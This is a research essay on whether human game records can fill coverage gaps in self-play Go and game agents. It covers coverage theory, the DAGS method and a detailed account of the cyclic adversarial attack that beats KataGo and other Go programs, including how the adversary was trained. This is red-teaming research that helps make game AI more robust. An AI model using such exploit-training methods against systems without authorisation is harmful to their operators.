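*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) analysed AlphaZero's chess games and found features that human games lacked, so self-play goes beyond human play in some respects. Human pretraining would be useful where the reverse is true and human games have features that self-play lacks. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero's network, although it was never trained on human games. Finding human concepts in an agent's network therefore doesn't show that the agent trained on human positions.

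### Human Go has moved towards the programs

The value of a human archive also depends on when people played the games, because Go players now learn from programs. Shin and colleagues compared 5.8 million professional moves with the moves KataGo rated best. They found that the quality of play hardly changed in the 66 years before 2016 and then improved.

Access to the programs seems to have caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Korean players who could not use such a program while in the army did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The review also cites a study in which the average quality of moves rose by two percentage points within two years of a free program's release, with younger players gaining the most.

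Novel moves in professional games have changed too. Shin and colleagues call a move novel if it is the first in a game to produce a sequence that no earlier game contains. After adjusting for the player and the stage of the game, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on their quality index before the programs, and 0.09 points lower afterwards. Novel moves in old games were therefore more likely to be mistakes, which led to the kind of position that self-play agents tend to avoid. Recent ones are more likely to be good moves that an agent might have found by itself.

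Human and program play have also converged more directly. Studies summarised in *Hybrid social learning* replayed 300 years of human games with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero and found that its moves matched the human ones increasingly often, with a steep rise from 2017. Removing games by programs from an archive doesn't rule out their influence on the human games. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* excludes games by programs from its collection of 31,559 games from 2016 to 2024, but the people who played the collected games could still have studied with programs.

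The convergence is far from complete, since about 60% of the professionals' moves over the whole period differed from KataGo's first choice. After 2016, the quality of these differing moves also improved, and players used such moves to leave known sequences earlier. Shin and colleagues take this as evidence that players did more than memorise the programs' moves. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* adds that the changes in Go openings look subtler when compared with earlier periods of the game's history.

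These findings have two limits as evidence about coverage. Shin and colleagues studied only the first 60 moves of each game, so they can't show whether play in middle-game fights and life-and-death problems has changed as much. They also used KataGo to evaluate the moves. If KataGo misjudges a kind of position, a professional's correct move there will look like a mistake, and the study will miss any gain in human skill at such positions.

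Older professional games and amateur games are probably better than recent professional games as a source of starting positions that fill gaps in self-play, even though the play in them is weaker.

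## Which positions must training cover before an agent is hard to exploit?

No training run can include every position in Go or chess, so every agent's training has gaps. To play well against sensible opponents, an agent needs practice in the positions that sensible play reaches. To resist every opponent, it also needs practice in the positions that arise when one side plays well and the other makes any legal moves. Human games mostly supply positions from sensible play.

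### A game with one odd move

A very small game shows the difference. The opponent moves first and chooses between two moves, Normal and Odd. Normal ends the game in a draw, worth 0. After Odd, the agent has two possible replies. The right one wins 1 point for the agent, and the natural one loses 1. An untrained agent gives the natural reply 90% of the time, so Odd gains the opponent

0.9 · 1 − 0.1 · 1 = 0.8

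points on average. With perfect play on both sides the game is a draw, so the agent's exploitability is 0.8.

The agent only has to find the right reply to Odd half the time, because an opponent who plays Odd gains 2p − 1 points on average, where p is the probability that the agent gives the natural but wrong reply. But the agent may never get to practice the right reply. Competent players expect it, so they never choose Odd, and records of their games contain only Normal. An agent trained on those records draws with every competent player but loses an average of 0.8 points per game to anyone who plays Odd.

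Self-play would probably correct this quickly. An untrained opponent often tries Odd, gains from it, and plays it more until the agent learns the reply. Odd then disappears from the training games, and the agent must retain the reply without further practice.

But suppose that Odd takes ten moves, that the opponent plays each of them with probability 1%, and that the first nine give no advantage on their own. The opponent would then complete Odd by chance about once in 10²⁰ games. AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million training games would have included an average of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ examples. Self-play would settle on Normal without reaching Odd, and the agent's results against itself would be the same as a perfect player's.

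People might play the strange moves more often than a program does, but they would have to play them much more often for Odd to be likely to appear in their games. If they play each move 2% of the time, Odd appears about 1,000 times as often as it does in the program's games, but still only once in 10¹⁷ games. At 10% per move, it appears once in 10 billion. But these figures assume that each move is chosen independently. A person who decides to build a strange shape will play all ten moves, so a single eccentric player could supply an example that would almost never arise by chance.

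### Unilateral coverage

In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) work out which recorded games contain enough information to learn unexploitable play. Their learner has a fixed dataset of moves and results and cannot play more games. It tries to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies (μ*, ν*) in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

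Let d_h^π(s, a, b) be the probability that two players following the strategy pair π reach state s at step h and choose moves a and b. Let d_h^ρ(s, a, b) be the same probability in the dataset. The dataset covers π if

d_h^π(s, a, b) / d_h^ρ(s, a, b) < ∞ for every h, s, a and b

In other words, anything that can happen under π must sometimes happen in the data. Cui and Du compare three conditions on the dataset. In the table, the agent plays μ and its opponent plays ν.

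| Condition | What the data must cover | In the small game |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium only | (μ*, ν*) | Normal |
| Unilateral coverage | (μ*, ν) and (μ, ν*), for every μ and ν | Normal, and Odd with the right reply |
| Full coverage | Every state and every combination of moves | Normal, and Odd with both replies |

Unilateral coverage, which Cui and Du call "unilateral concentration", formalizes the idea of covering the positions that arise when one side plays well and the other does anything. They prove that such coverage is sufficient for learning an equilibrium and that no weaker condition is.

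Training that covers only the equilibrium isn't enough, because a learner can't identify a strategy as an equilibrium without information about what the alternatives would have earned. Cui and Du show this with two games that differ in a single payoff. Each payoff is the amount the first player wins from the second.

| | Second player plays b₁ | Second player plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First player plays a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
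| First player plays a₂ | 0 in one game, 1 in the other | 0.75 |

The dataset contains every combination except a₂ with b₁. If the missing payoff is 0, the equilibrium is a₁ with b₁. If it is 1, the equilibrium is a₂ with b₂. Both pairs are in the data, but the data don't show which game is being played. Whatever strategies the learner chooses, perfect opponents could gain a total of 0.25 or more against them in at least one of the games. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. The same argument applies to turn-based games such as Go and chess.

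The algorithm succeeds under unilateral coverage because it is pessimistic. For each player, it lowers the estimated value of moves that have few examples, so a move never looks good just because it is rare in the data. In the small game, unilateral coverage guarantees some examples of Odd followed by the right reply, which wins. If the natural reply is missing from the data, the algorithm gives it the lowest possible value and chooses the right reply instead.

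How much data the algorithm needs depends on how often the deviations appear. In a turn-based game with S states and H steps, the remaining gap after n recorded games is at most about

√(C* · S · H³ / n)

ignoring constants and logarithms. C* is the largest value of the ratio above over all the strategy pairs that unilateral coverage requires. To reach a given gap, n therefore has to grow in proportion to C*. In the ten-move version of the small game, an opponent who wants to play Odd gets there every time, while the data contain it once in 10²⁰ games, so C* is at least 10²⁰. Strictly speaking the data cover Odd, but no one could collect enough of them.

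Unilateral coverage requires much less than full coverage, but still far more than anyone could record. Suppose a game lasts 20 moves with 10 options at each. It can be played in 10²⁰ ways, but at least one side follows a fixed equilibrium strategy in only about 2 × 10¹⁰ of them. With 200 moves and 250 options, which is closer to Go, that smaller number is still about 10²⁴⁰.

Later work keeps the same condition in other settings. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) describes unilateral coverage as necessary and sufficient even in games where the players' interests are not directly opposed. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) studies zero-sum games with a D_KL penalty, the kind used in human regularisation. With the penalty, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the amount of data, so cutting the error to a tenth takes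 about 10 times as much data instead of 100. This result also assumes unilateral coverage, so the penalty reduces the amount of data needed but does not make up for missing positions.

### Copying good players perfectly

An agent that imitates experts faces a harder version of the problem, because it sees their moves but not what other moves would have earned. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang et al., 2024) proves that an imitator can match its experts exactly in every state the experts reach and still be badly exploitable. The possible loss grows in proportion to the game's length. Even unlimited records of expert play don't prevent this, because a player who deviates can lead the imitator into a state where the experts' behaviour is unknown.

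*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that an exact copy of equilibrium players has zero exploitability if the experts' games reach every state. No one could record enough Go games to meet that condition, but the result confirms that missing states are what make an imitator exploitable. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) proves that when states are missing, an imitator that doesn't know the rewards can remain exploitable even if it knows exactly how each move changes the state.

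*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-state game almost the same as Normal and Odd. The second player chooses between a state worth nothing and a contest that the first player should win. Equilibrium players never reach the contest, so an imitator of the first player has no examples of how to play it. The second player can then profit by choosing the contest, although that choice would lose against a competent opponent.

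Training therefore has to cover more than rational deviations, meaning those that don't worsen a player's result against an equilibrium opponent. Odd is not rational in this sense, because it turns a draw into a loss against someone who knows the reply, but it is the best possible move against an agent that doesn't. Freihaut and colleagues prove that covering every rational deviation is not enough for any method that imitates a fixed set of records.

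The proposed remedy is to let the learner visit states that equilibrium play never reaches and ask an expert what they would do there. The number of questions needed then no longer depends on what the original games covered. With the new algorithm, halving the exploitability takes about four times as many questions, compared with 256 times as many for the earlier method.

An archive of human games doesn't let the agent ask an expert for the right reply, but self-play can partly make up for this. If a game starts after Odd, the agent tries both replies and learns from the results which one wins, so it doesn't need a record of anyone playing the right one.

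### When the agent can play more games

The proofs by Cui and Du treat every state separately, but a self-play agent's neural network can apply what it learned in one position to similar ones, as AlphaGo seems to have done in handicap games. An agent whose training leaves gaps in coverage may therefore still play well, although the proofs don't guarantee it.

A Go or chess program can also use the rules to search ahead. In the small game, searching one move ahead would find the right reply. Gaps in training are more dangerous when a move's consequences lie beyond the reach of the search, because the program then has to rely on its value network.

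Self-play agents are also less safe because, unlike the pessimistic algorithm, programs like AlphaZero don't mark down unfamiliar moves. If training included no examples of the natural reply losing, the network could rate that reply highly. Such an agent might need examples of both replies, which is more than unilateral coverage provides.

Generating new games doesn't remove the coverage problem either. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) analyses two agents that learn by playing each other, each adjusting its policy according to its own results. It proves that they can converge to an equilibrium, but the guarantee is weaker if an agent playing its best response would often visit states where games rarely start. The paper also notes that this kind of learning can explore hard-to-reach states too little. Designers can address this by starting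 some games in those states.

### Starting from a demonstration

This idea came from single-player games. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) applied it to an Atari game in which random actions earn a reward only about once in half a million steps. To get the first key, the player has to go down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder.

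Salimans and Chen recorded one human game and started the agent near the end of that game. Once at least 20% of the agent's attempts matched the human score from that point, they moved the start a little earlier, repeating this until the agent could play from the beginning. If a reward requires N exact actions, with two choices at each step, random exploration needs around 2^N steps, while this method needs around N². For N = 20, that is about a million compared with 400.

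The demonstration scored 71,500 points and the trained agent scored 74,500. The agent learned from the game's rewards instead of copying the human, and it picked up some diamonds that the human had missed. Salimans and Chen credit Hosu and Rebedea (2016) with the idea of starting the agent from states in a demonstration, but found that moving the starting point gradually backwards was vital.

The agent lost most of its score when it was pushed off its usual path. Its average fell to 10,000 when the game randomly repeated its previous action a quarter of the time. People also do worse under such disturbances, though Salimans and Chen thought the effect was smaller. A hostile opponent could choose disturbances deliberately instead of at random.

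Researchers have since used the same technique in two-player games. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) describes a method that automatically chooses intermediate starting states, and KataGo starts some games from human and other outside positions. Trudeau and Bowling tried starting from positions in earlier self-play games and from positions that the agent's search had considered, even if no game had reached them. Tsai and colleagues report that the two sources gave similar results.

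### Data-Augmented Game Starts

Lanier and colleagues extend the technique to two-player games with hidden information. Their method, Data-Augmented Game Starts (DAGS), uses the mixture given earlier, in which a share β of training games start from recorded positions drawn from d_D and the rest start normally. DAGS does not gradually move the starting positions towards the beginning of the game, and it needs only the positions from the records.

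To test DAGS, Lanier and colleagues needed games that are hard to explore but small enough for them to calculate exploitability exactly. They started with Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, and a four-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game. They then made each move harder to carry out by requiring the agent to walk 10 or 20 steps across a grid to the square for its chosen move, with no time to spare. If it missed the square, it forfeited the game.

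The walk makes exploration much harder without changing the strategy. At each step the agent can move in one of four directions or stay still, so random movement reaches a particular square 20 steps away at most about once in 500 million attempts, and training lasted only 16 million steps. Because the players can't affect each other's walks, Lanier and colleagues could convert a trained agent's behaviour into a strategy for the original small game and calculate its exploitability there.

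The recorded positions came from 1,000 games for each version, played by a simple program. It always walked to the right square but picked its move in the underlying game at random.

Without the walk, ordinary self-play and DAGS reached similarly low exploitability. With a 10-step walk in Goofspiel, ordinary self-play got stuck at about 4 to 6, while DAGS got substantially lower. With a 20-step walk, ordinary self-play stayed at about 6.0, which Lanier and colleagues describe as no meaningful learning, while DAGS kept improving. The pattern in Kuhn poker was the same but weaker.

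In Goofspiel, starting every game from a recorded position (β = 1) worked better than starting only half of them that way. Lanier and colleagues suggest that the agent learned little from games that began at the normal start, because it usually forfeited before doing anything useful.

The DAGS paper does not compare DAGS with pretraining on the same games. It says that pretraining might also work well in its tests, because walking to a square is easy to imitate. It predicts that DAGS will have a larger advantage in games with complicated controls and few records, but does not test this.

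### A bias from hidden information

In Go and chess, both players see the whole position, so the best move doesn't depend on how often training games start from that position. In a game with hidden information, a player has to estimate that information from how games usually go, and starting training games from recorded positions can distort the estimate.

Lanier and colleagues built a game to show this. Player 1 secretly chooses A or B, and then player 2 does the same. The numbers are what player 1 wins.

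| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays A | −1 | 1 |
| Player 1 plays B | 1 | −10 |

In equilibrium, both players choose A with probability 11/13, and player 1 loses an average of 9/13 of a point. If some training games start just after player 1's move, from positions reached by random play, player 1 has chosen B in half of those games instead of 2/13 of them. In those games, player 2 averages 4.5 points by choosing B and zero by choosing A, so training pushes player 2 towards B. In the real game, player 1 could then choose A every time and win a point whenever player 2 chooses B.

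The experiments showed this bias. Without the grid walk, ordinary self-play reached almost zero exploitability in this game, while β = 1 settled above 0.7. Kuhn poker and Goofspiel showed little sign of the bias, so it is worth checking for but not certain to occur.

Lanier and colleagues' remedy is to add a flag to what the agent sees, 0 for a normal start and 1 for a recorded one, and train with β between 0 and 1. The agent can then learn different behaviour for the two cases. In real games the flag is always 0, so the agent uses what it learned for normal starts. Lanier and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of the flagged game, with the flag set to 0, is also an equilibrium of the original game. With β = 0.5, the flagged agent explored well in the version with a 20-step walk and largely avoided the bias.

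The proof describes the equilibrium but doesn't show that training will find it. If Odd appears only in recorded starts, the agent practises its reply only with the flag at 1. In a real game it has to reply with the flag at 0, so what it learned has to transfer through the weights that the two cases share. This worked in the experiments, but the flag also allows the network to treat the two cases differently. Perfect-information games avoid the problem because they don't need the flag.

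Hidden information can also change how much coverage is necessary. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* that hidden information affects how equilibrium players behave, and therefore which situations the data must include.

### Would skilled players' games contain Odd?

DAGS assumes that skilled people provide what Lanier and colleagues call "good coverage of high-level strategies relevant to equilibrium play". This assumption fails in the small game, where skilled players never choose Odd, so d_D gives Odd probability zero and no value of β will start a game there. DAGS would give the agent more practice in Normal but leave its exploitability at 0.8.

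The experiments couldn't reveal this problem because the program that generated the records chose its moves at random. In the one-move version of the small game, it would have played Odd in about half of its 1,000 games. The results are good evidence only for seeds that cover every strategy. Lanier and colleagues could test for the problem in their own games by generating records from skilled play and measuring exploitability again.

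The assumption is more plausible for the games they have in mind, such as StarCraft and the shooting game Counter-Strike. They argue that players of these games use a fairly small number of broad strategies, and that most of the difficulty is in carrying them out. Thousands of people may well have tried nearly all of these strategies. Go is harder to separate into strategy and execution, and a weakness can depend on one particular arrangement of stones, as in the attacks on Go programs.

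Games by weaker players could help, because they contain mistakes. Suppose that one recorded position in 10,000 comes after the full ten moves of Odd, and that 5% of training games start from recorded positions. One training game in 200,000 would then start after Odd, or about 470 of the 93.4 million games in KataGo's public run. A small number of strange human games could therefore give the agent practice that ordinary self-play would never provide.

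The records don't have to contain all of Odd. If a game starts after nine of the ten moves, the opponent completes Odd by chance one time in 100. The tenth move is then rewarded, so self-play makes it more common from that position until the agent learns the reply. But if people never get beyond the first three moves, the opponent has to play the other seven by chance, which happens in only one in 10¹⁴ of the games that start there.

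## Do agents that learned from human games share the blind spots of self-play agents?

The cyclic attack in Go is a real counterpart to Odd. An adversary that plays ordinary Go at about a beginner's level lets KataGo build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) report that the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. They estimate that this KataGo network plays better than any human with more than about 128 visits.

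The attack also works against several other programs, but it is not certain that any of them started from human games. The evidence about human pretraining is therefore indirect, and how to interpret it depends on why the programs fail.

### How the adversary learned

The victim was a KataGo network from June 2022. The adversary started from random weights and played only against frozen copies of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because it was meant to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When its search reached a position where KataGo had to move, the adversary sampled the reply from KataGo's policy network. This requires the ability to run KataGo's network on any position, but not access to its weights.

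A random player would almost never beat KataGo, so the adversary first trained against an early, weak KataGo network that didn't search. Whenever the adversary won more than half its games, it moved on to a stronger network. Later, it had to win three quarters of its games before KataGo searched more, up to 131,072 visits per move.

The first adversary trained this way exploited a different weakness. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing too early and repeated the training, which produced the cyclic attack. The cyclic attack also works without this change, since the 97.3% result is against the ordinary version of KataGo.

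After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was capturing large groups with few liberties, and most of these groups were not rings. From about 270 million steps it relied mostly on rings, and towards the end of training this also worked against an opponent that searches. KataGo's trouble with large groups therefore seems to extend beyond rings, at least when it plays without search.

In all, the adversary trained on about 1 million games, compared with 56.6 million for its victim.

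Starting from random weights may have helped the adversary discover the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) started an adversary from the victim's own weights instead. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point other adversaries had clearly improved. It might have improved later, but the result suggests that a strong player's habits can keep an agent from discovering the attack. An agent that starts from strong human play could have the same difficulty.

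### How a game unfolds

The Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team analysed a typical win, in which KataGo had 1,600 visits per move:

1. The adversary plays poor moves from the start. Before move 10, KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 90%.
2. At move 20, the adversary begins a small square group that looks dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it stays close to the edges, and KataGo takes most of the centre.
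3. KataGo surrounds the small group with a chain that closes into a ring. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside, which takes more than 100 moves.
4. Until move 189, KataGo could save the ring with a simple move, one that a person who had played for only a few months might find. After move 189 it is too late.
5. The game goes on for another 109 moves, but KataGo cannot recover.

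In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply just one move before the capture.

More search makes KataGo less vulnerable to the adversary but does not remove the weakness. The adversary won 82% of 50 games when KataGo had a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games when it had ten million. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five.

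The adversary also learned to set longer traps. Against KataGo with 1,600 visits, the last chance to save the ring came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. Against KataGo with ten million visits, it came 8.4 moves before. A human expert can read a sequence of that length if it is simple, and a search of a billion visits should be able to cover it. But if the value network rates the ring as safe, the search rarely explores the lines that lead to its capture.

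### Beginners defend against it

Sensible players seldom produce a large surrounded ring. One player has to start a group that looks dead and give up much of the board, and the other has to ignore the danger while the ring loses its liberties. Wang and colleagues describe such rings as normally very rare. They give no count from human games, but an archive of those games probably contains few examples.

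Yet people can defend against the attack easily. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a Go novice, beat the adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS server, where it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. Its search modelled human opponents as if they replied like KataGo, which may have lost it some games. The usual defence is to capture the group inside the ring first, since that group has few liberties. According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur can find the right defence almost every time.

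People can presumably defend rings without having seen many of them, because they can count a group's liberties whatever its shape. Game records contain people's moves but not their method. A network that learns to predict those moves may find a different method that works on ordinary groups but fails on rings. If so, pretraining would not give an agent the human skill at defending rings.

Human games could still help by accident. As the adversary trained against stronger opponents, its win rate against an early KataGo network fell. The team's expert suspects that the early network made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save the group, and that it didn't judge the positions any better than the stronger ones did. Wang and colleagues compare this to human beginners, who often defend because they can't tell whether they need to. A policy learned from amateur games might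 give such moves more probability, so the search would try them sooner.

This protection might not last. Tseng and colleagues point out that beginners who rush to capture stones may block an attack without understanding it, but lose the habit as they improve. Self-play would probably remove the habit too, since an unnecessary defensive move wastes a turn against an ordinary opponent.

### The same attack against other programs

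Wang and colleagues tried the adversary, without retraining it, on two other strong programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). The samples are too small to show that either program is more vulnerable than the other. Both searched deeply, with up to 40,000 visits per move for Leela Zero and 80,000 search steps for ELF OpenGo, according to *Transfer*, a page on the project's website. An earlier ELF network beat several of the world's top 30 players with 80,000 steps.

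These win rates probably understate the weakness, because the adversary's search kept predicting KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's. A person can adapt to the opponent, and Pelrine, the team's Go expert, carried out the attack without computer help after studying the adversary's games. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096. He also won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, then the strongest available on KGS. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. In a separate game, he gave it nine handicap stones and still won.

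Other players have since used the attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. Wang and colleagues report that an earlier adversary, trained in a similar way, won 65% of games against a copy of AlphaZero with 800 visits, though not necessarily by using rings.

### What the victims learned from

The table sorts the programs by their use of human data. It includes a vision transformer, a different type of network that Tseng and colleagues trained to test whether the usual network design causes the weakness.

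| Program | Human games in training | Result against the cyclic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | None | Lost 6.1% of games to the adversary; lost to people |
| ELF OpenGo | None | Lost 3.5% of games to the adversary; lost to people |
| Sai | None | Lost to people |
| Vision transformer | None | Lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary and 78% to a retrained one |
| KataGo, June 2022 | Some starting positions | Lost 97.3% of games |
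| FineArt | Unknown | Lost to people |
| Golaxy | Unknown | Vulnerable, according to Tseng and colleagues |

Tseng and colleagues report that KataGo starts 14% of its self-play games from custom positions that rarely come up in ordinary self-play. That figure comes from a comment David Wu made in 2023, more than a year after the victim, the June 2022 network, was trained. Wu also discussed such games in a 2021 comment. He doesn't give the share for the victim in either comment, but it came from the public run, which continued the 2020 run and kept using outside positions.

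About 58% of the victim's training data came from the public run, which is about 33 million games if the number of games was proportional to the amount of data. If between 5% (the lowest figure for the 2020 experiments) and 14% of those games started from outside positions, that makes between 1.6 and 4.6 million such games.

KataGo therefore probably did not learn to judge large rings from millions of games started from outside positions. This is some evidence that ordinary human positions would not fix the problem, but only some of the positions came from human games, and the developers had chosen some to correct other weaknesses. KataGo also never started from weights trained on human games, so its losses don't test human pretraining.

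FineArt might be such a test. Tencent makes FineArt, Beijing Shenke Technology makes Golaxy, and both programs are closed. Tseng and colleagues think the two probably follow the same design principles as other Go programs, but this doesn't settle whether their makers used human games. FineArt won a computer Go tournament in March 2017, seven months before DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, so its first version may well have learned from human games, as AlphaGo did. The version that people beat with the cyclic attack could have trained from scratch. If its training instead built on weights learned from human games, its losses would show that human pretraining does not reliably prevent this blind spot. Finding out would require Tencent to disclose how it trained that version.

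### Is the network's design to blame?

Most Go programs use a convolutional network, in which each layer computes its result for a point on the board mainly from nearby points. Information about one side of a large ring may therefore need many layers to reach the other side, although KataGo's networks also have some components that combine information from the whole board. In 2023, Wu, posting on the forum LessWrong as polytope, suggested how this could cause the weakness. According to Tseng and colleagues' summary of his comment, the network may learn a local method for judging whether a group is alive, and that method may fail on larger groups.

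A local method of counting liberties could fail on a ring in particular. Suppose that a network passes a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's liberties along the way. Along an open chain, the total at the last stone is correct, provided that no two stones share a liberty. Around a ring, the total returns to the first stone, and the same liberties are added again. A ring with two liberties would appear to have four after two rounds and six after three, so it would look safe when the opponent was close to capturing it. Real networks may compute something quite different.

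There is good evidence that the ring itself confuses the networks. Tseng and colleagues built an 11×11 position in which Black is winning, but with 512 visits their vision transformer put White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When they swapped a single stone so that the ring no longer closed, White's chance fell to 1.7%. Wang and colleagues made similar small changes and found that the activity inside KataGo's network differed little in the early layers, but a few parts of layer 26 responded very differently to the ring. Breaking the ring may not always prevent the error, though, because the team's expert also found a game in which KataGo misjudged a group one stone short of a ring.

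The vision transformer tests the first part of Wu's suggestion. It divides the board into 2×2 patches, and each layer can compare any two patches, so information can cross the board in one step. Tseng and colleagues trained it entirely on games played by transformers, without KataGo's outside positions. They estimate that with 32,768 visits per move, it plays at the level of top professionals. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals.

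The transformer had the same weakness as KataGo. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer using the attack.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network by nearly the same method, again without outside positions. It was highly vulnerable to the adversary retrained against the transformer. In both networks, the weakness appeared early in training and showed no sign of going away. More training made the networks stronger but also more vulnerable to the original adversary.

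*Vision transformer*, the project's page on this experiment, concludes that convolutional networks are not the root cause of the weakness. The experiment shows that the weakness can occur without them, but it doesn't refute Wu's idea of a local method. A network that can use information from the whole board might still learn a local method if that method works on nearly every group in its training games. The transformer also kept KataGo's input features and output layers, so only the middle of the network was new. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer or some other design would do better.

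*ResTNet* (2024) combines convolutional layers with a transformer. Tseng and colleagues report that it handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but was still vulnerable. They describe its training data together with that of a separate transformer project, saying that the two used games by convolutional programs and by humans, so it is unclear whether ResTNet itself learned from human games. If it did, the result would suggest that training on some human games doesn't fully remove the weakness, but the effect of those games couldn't be separated from that of the program games.

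### Self-play, or any games without rings?

With convolutional networks ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likely cause. Because both sides judge positions in the same way, the agent can settle on a method of judging groups that neither side ever tests. They also allow that the weakness may come from deep learning in general.

The experiments cannot separate these explanations, because every network that Tseng and colleagues trained learned from self-play. The results also fit a third possibility, that a network will misjudge rings after training on any games in which rings are rare. Rings are probably rare in archives of human games. Differences in strength and style among human players should help a network with many kinds of position, but they will help little with rings if hardly anyone builds one and then has to defend it.

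KataGo's Human SL network, which learned to predict human moves, would allow an easy first test. Researchers could give it pairs of positions that differ by one stone, only one of which has a closed ring, and check whether it predicts the saving move in both. If it did, that would suggest that human games contain something self-play lacks. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret unless the network was set to imitate strong players, since weaker players might miss the move themselves.

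### The transformer and the flying dagger

The transformer also lost a game that began with an opening people know well. The professional Ryan Li started the flying dagger joseki on moves 8 to 12 of their first game. The transformer made slight errors, then larger ones at moves 34, 36 and 38, and Li won. He agreed to avoid the joseki in a second game, which the transformer won by four points.

KataGo's early networks had trouble with the same joseki, the flying dagger, until the developers added positions from it. The transformer trained without those positions, so it is a rough substitute for the missing comparison with a KataGo-style agent that never trained on outside positions. It is only a rough one because the transformer had about a fortieth of the June 2022 network's training and was much weaker with the same amount of search. Although this was only one game, it fits the view that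 self-play alone can leave an agent weak in the flying dagger and that positions from human play can help.

KataGo seemed to avoid the joseki in 2020, but the transformer did not. In the second game it gave Li a chance to start the flying dagger on move 11, and he declined. An agent can therefore misplay an opening that it does not avoid, perhaps because its self-play games rarely follow the variations a professional would choose.

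Rings are different because people had not explored them either. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many amateurs and professionals played against it and used it for analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them exploited the weakness until they had seen the adversary do it. If thousands of people playing against KataGo didn't find the attack, records of games between people probably contain few examples of defending against it.

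### Lee Sedol's move 78

AlphaGo kept using a human-trained policy throughout its games, so it would be an ideal program to test with the cyclic attack, but DeepMind never released it. The best available evidence of a blind spot in AlphaGo is game four of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which Lee won after playing an unexpected move in the centre at move 78. According to press reports after the match, AlphaGo had estimated the probability of a human playing that move at about 1 in 10,000.

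A policy trained to imitate people gave almost no probability to a move that one of the world's best players chose. The policy learned from strong amateurs, few of whom would have found the move, so the estimate may have accurately predicted how they would play. But an agent that relies on typical human moves to guide its search can overlook exceptional moves that may expose its weaknesses.

The low probability alone does not explain the loss, because AlphaGo gave a similar probability to its own move 37 in game two and its search chose that move anyway. In game four, AlphaGo also misjudged the position after Lee's move. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote at the time that AlphaGo still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, and that this estimate fell only around move 87. The delay resembles KataGo's late reaction to losing a ring, but the position was an ordinary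 fight and the cause may have been quite different.

The game also doesn't show whether human data caused the error or merely failed to prevent it. AlphaGo's value network learned from games that the human-trained policy began and the self-play policy finished, so both policies could have left gaps in its training. Anyone can check how a current self-play program judges the position after move 78, but without access to AlphaGo, there is no human-trained program of the same design to compare it with.

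## Does adding the missing positions remove the blind spot?

Once the cyclic attack was public, KataGo's developers knew which positions the network misjudged and could start self-play games from them. The results give a rough upper limit on how much ordinary human games could help with rings. If tens of thousands of games that begin with a ring on the board don't remove the weakness, an archive of human games with a few accidental rings is unlikely to remove it.

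### Seeding KataGo with rings

In December 2022, the developers began starting 0.08% of the public run's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. Tseng and colleagues report that the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other kinds of ring and the developers added positions for those too. As with KataGo's other outside positions, nobody had to supply the right moves for these positions.

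Between then and May 2024, the run produced about 1.26 billion training samples, or roughly 25 million games at its average of about 51 samples per game. At a rate of 0.08% to 0.3%, between 20,000 and 75,000 of those games would have started from rings.

Ordinary games offer far less practice. In the comments on *Go has been un-solved*, a LessWrong post about the attack, Wu guesses that fewer than 0.1% of games contain a large ring that isn't already safe for some other reason. He says a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years. Even at 0.1%, only 160 of the 160,000 games in AlphaGo's KGS archive would contain such a ring.

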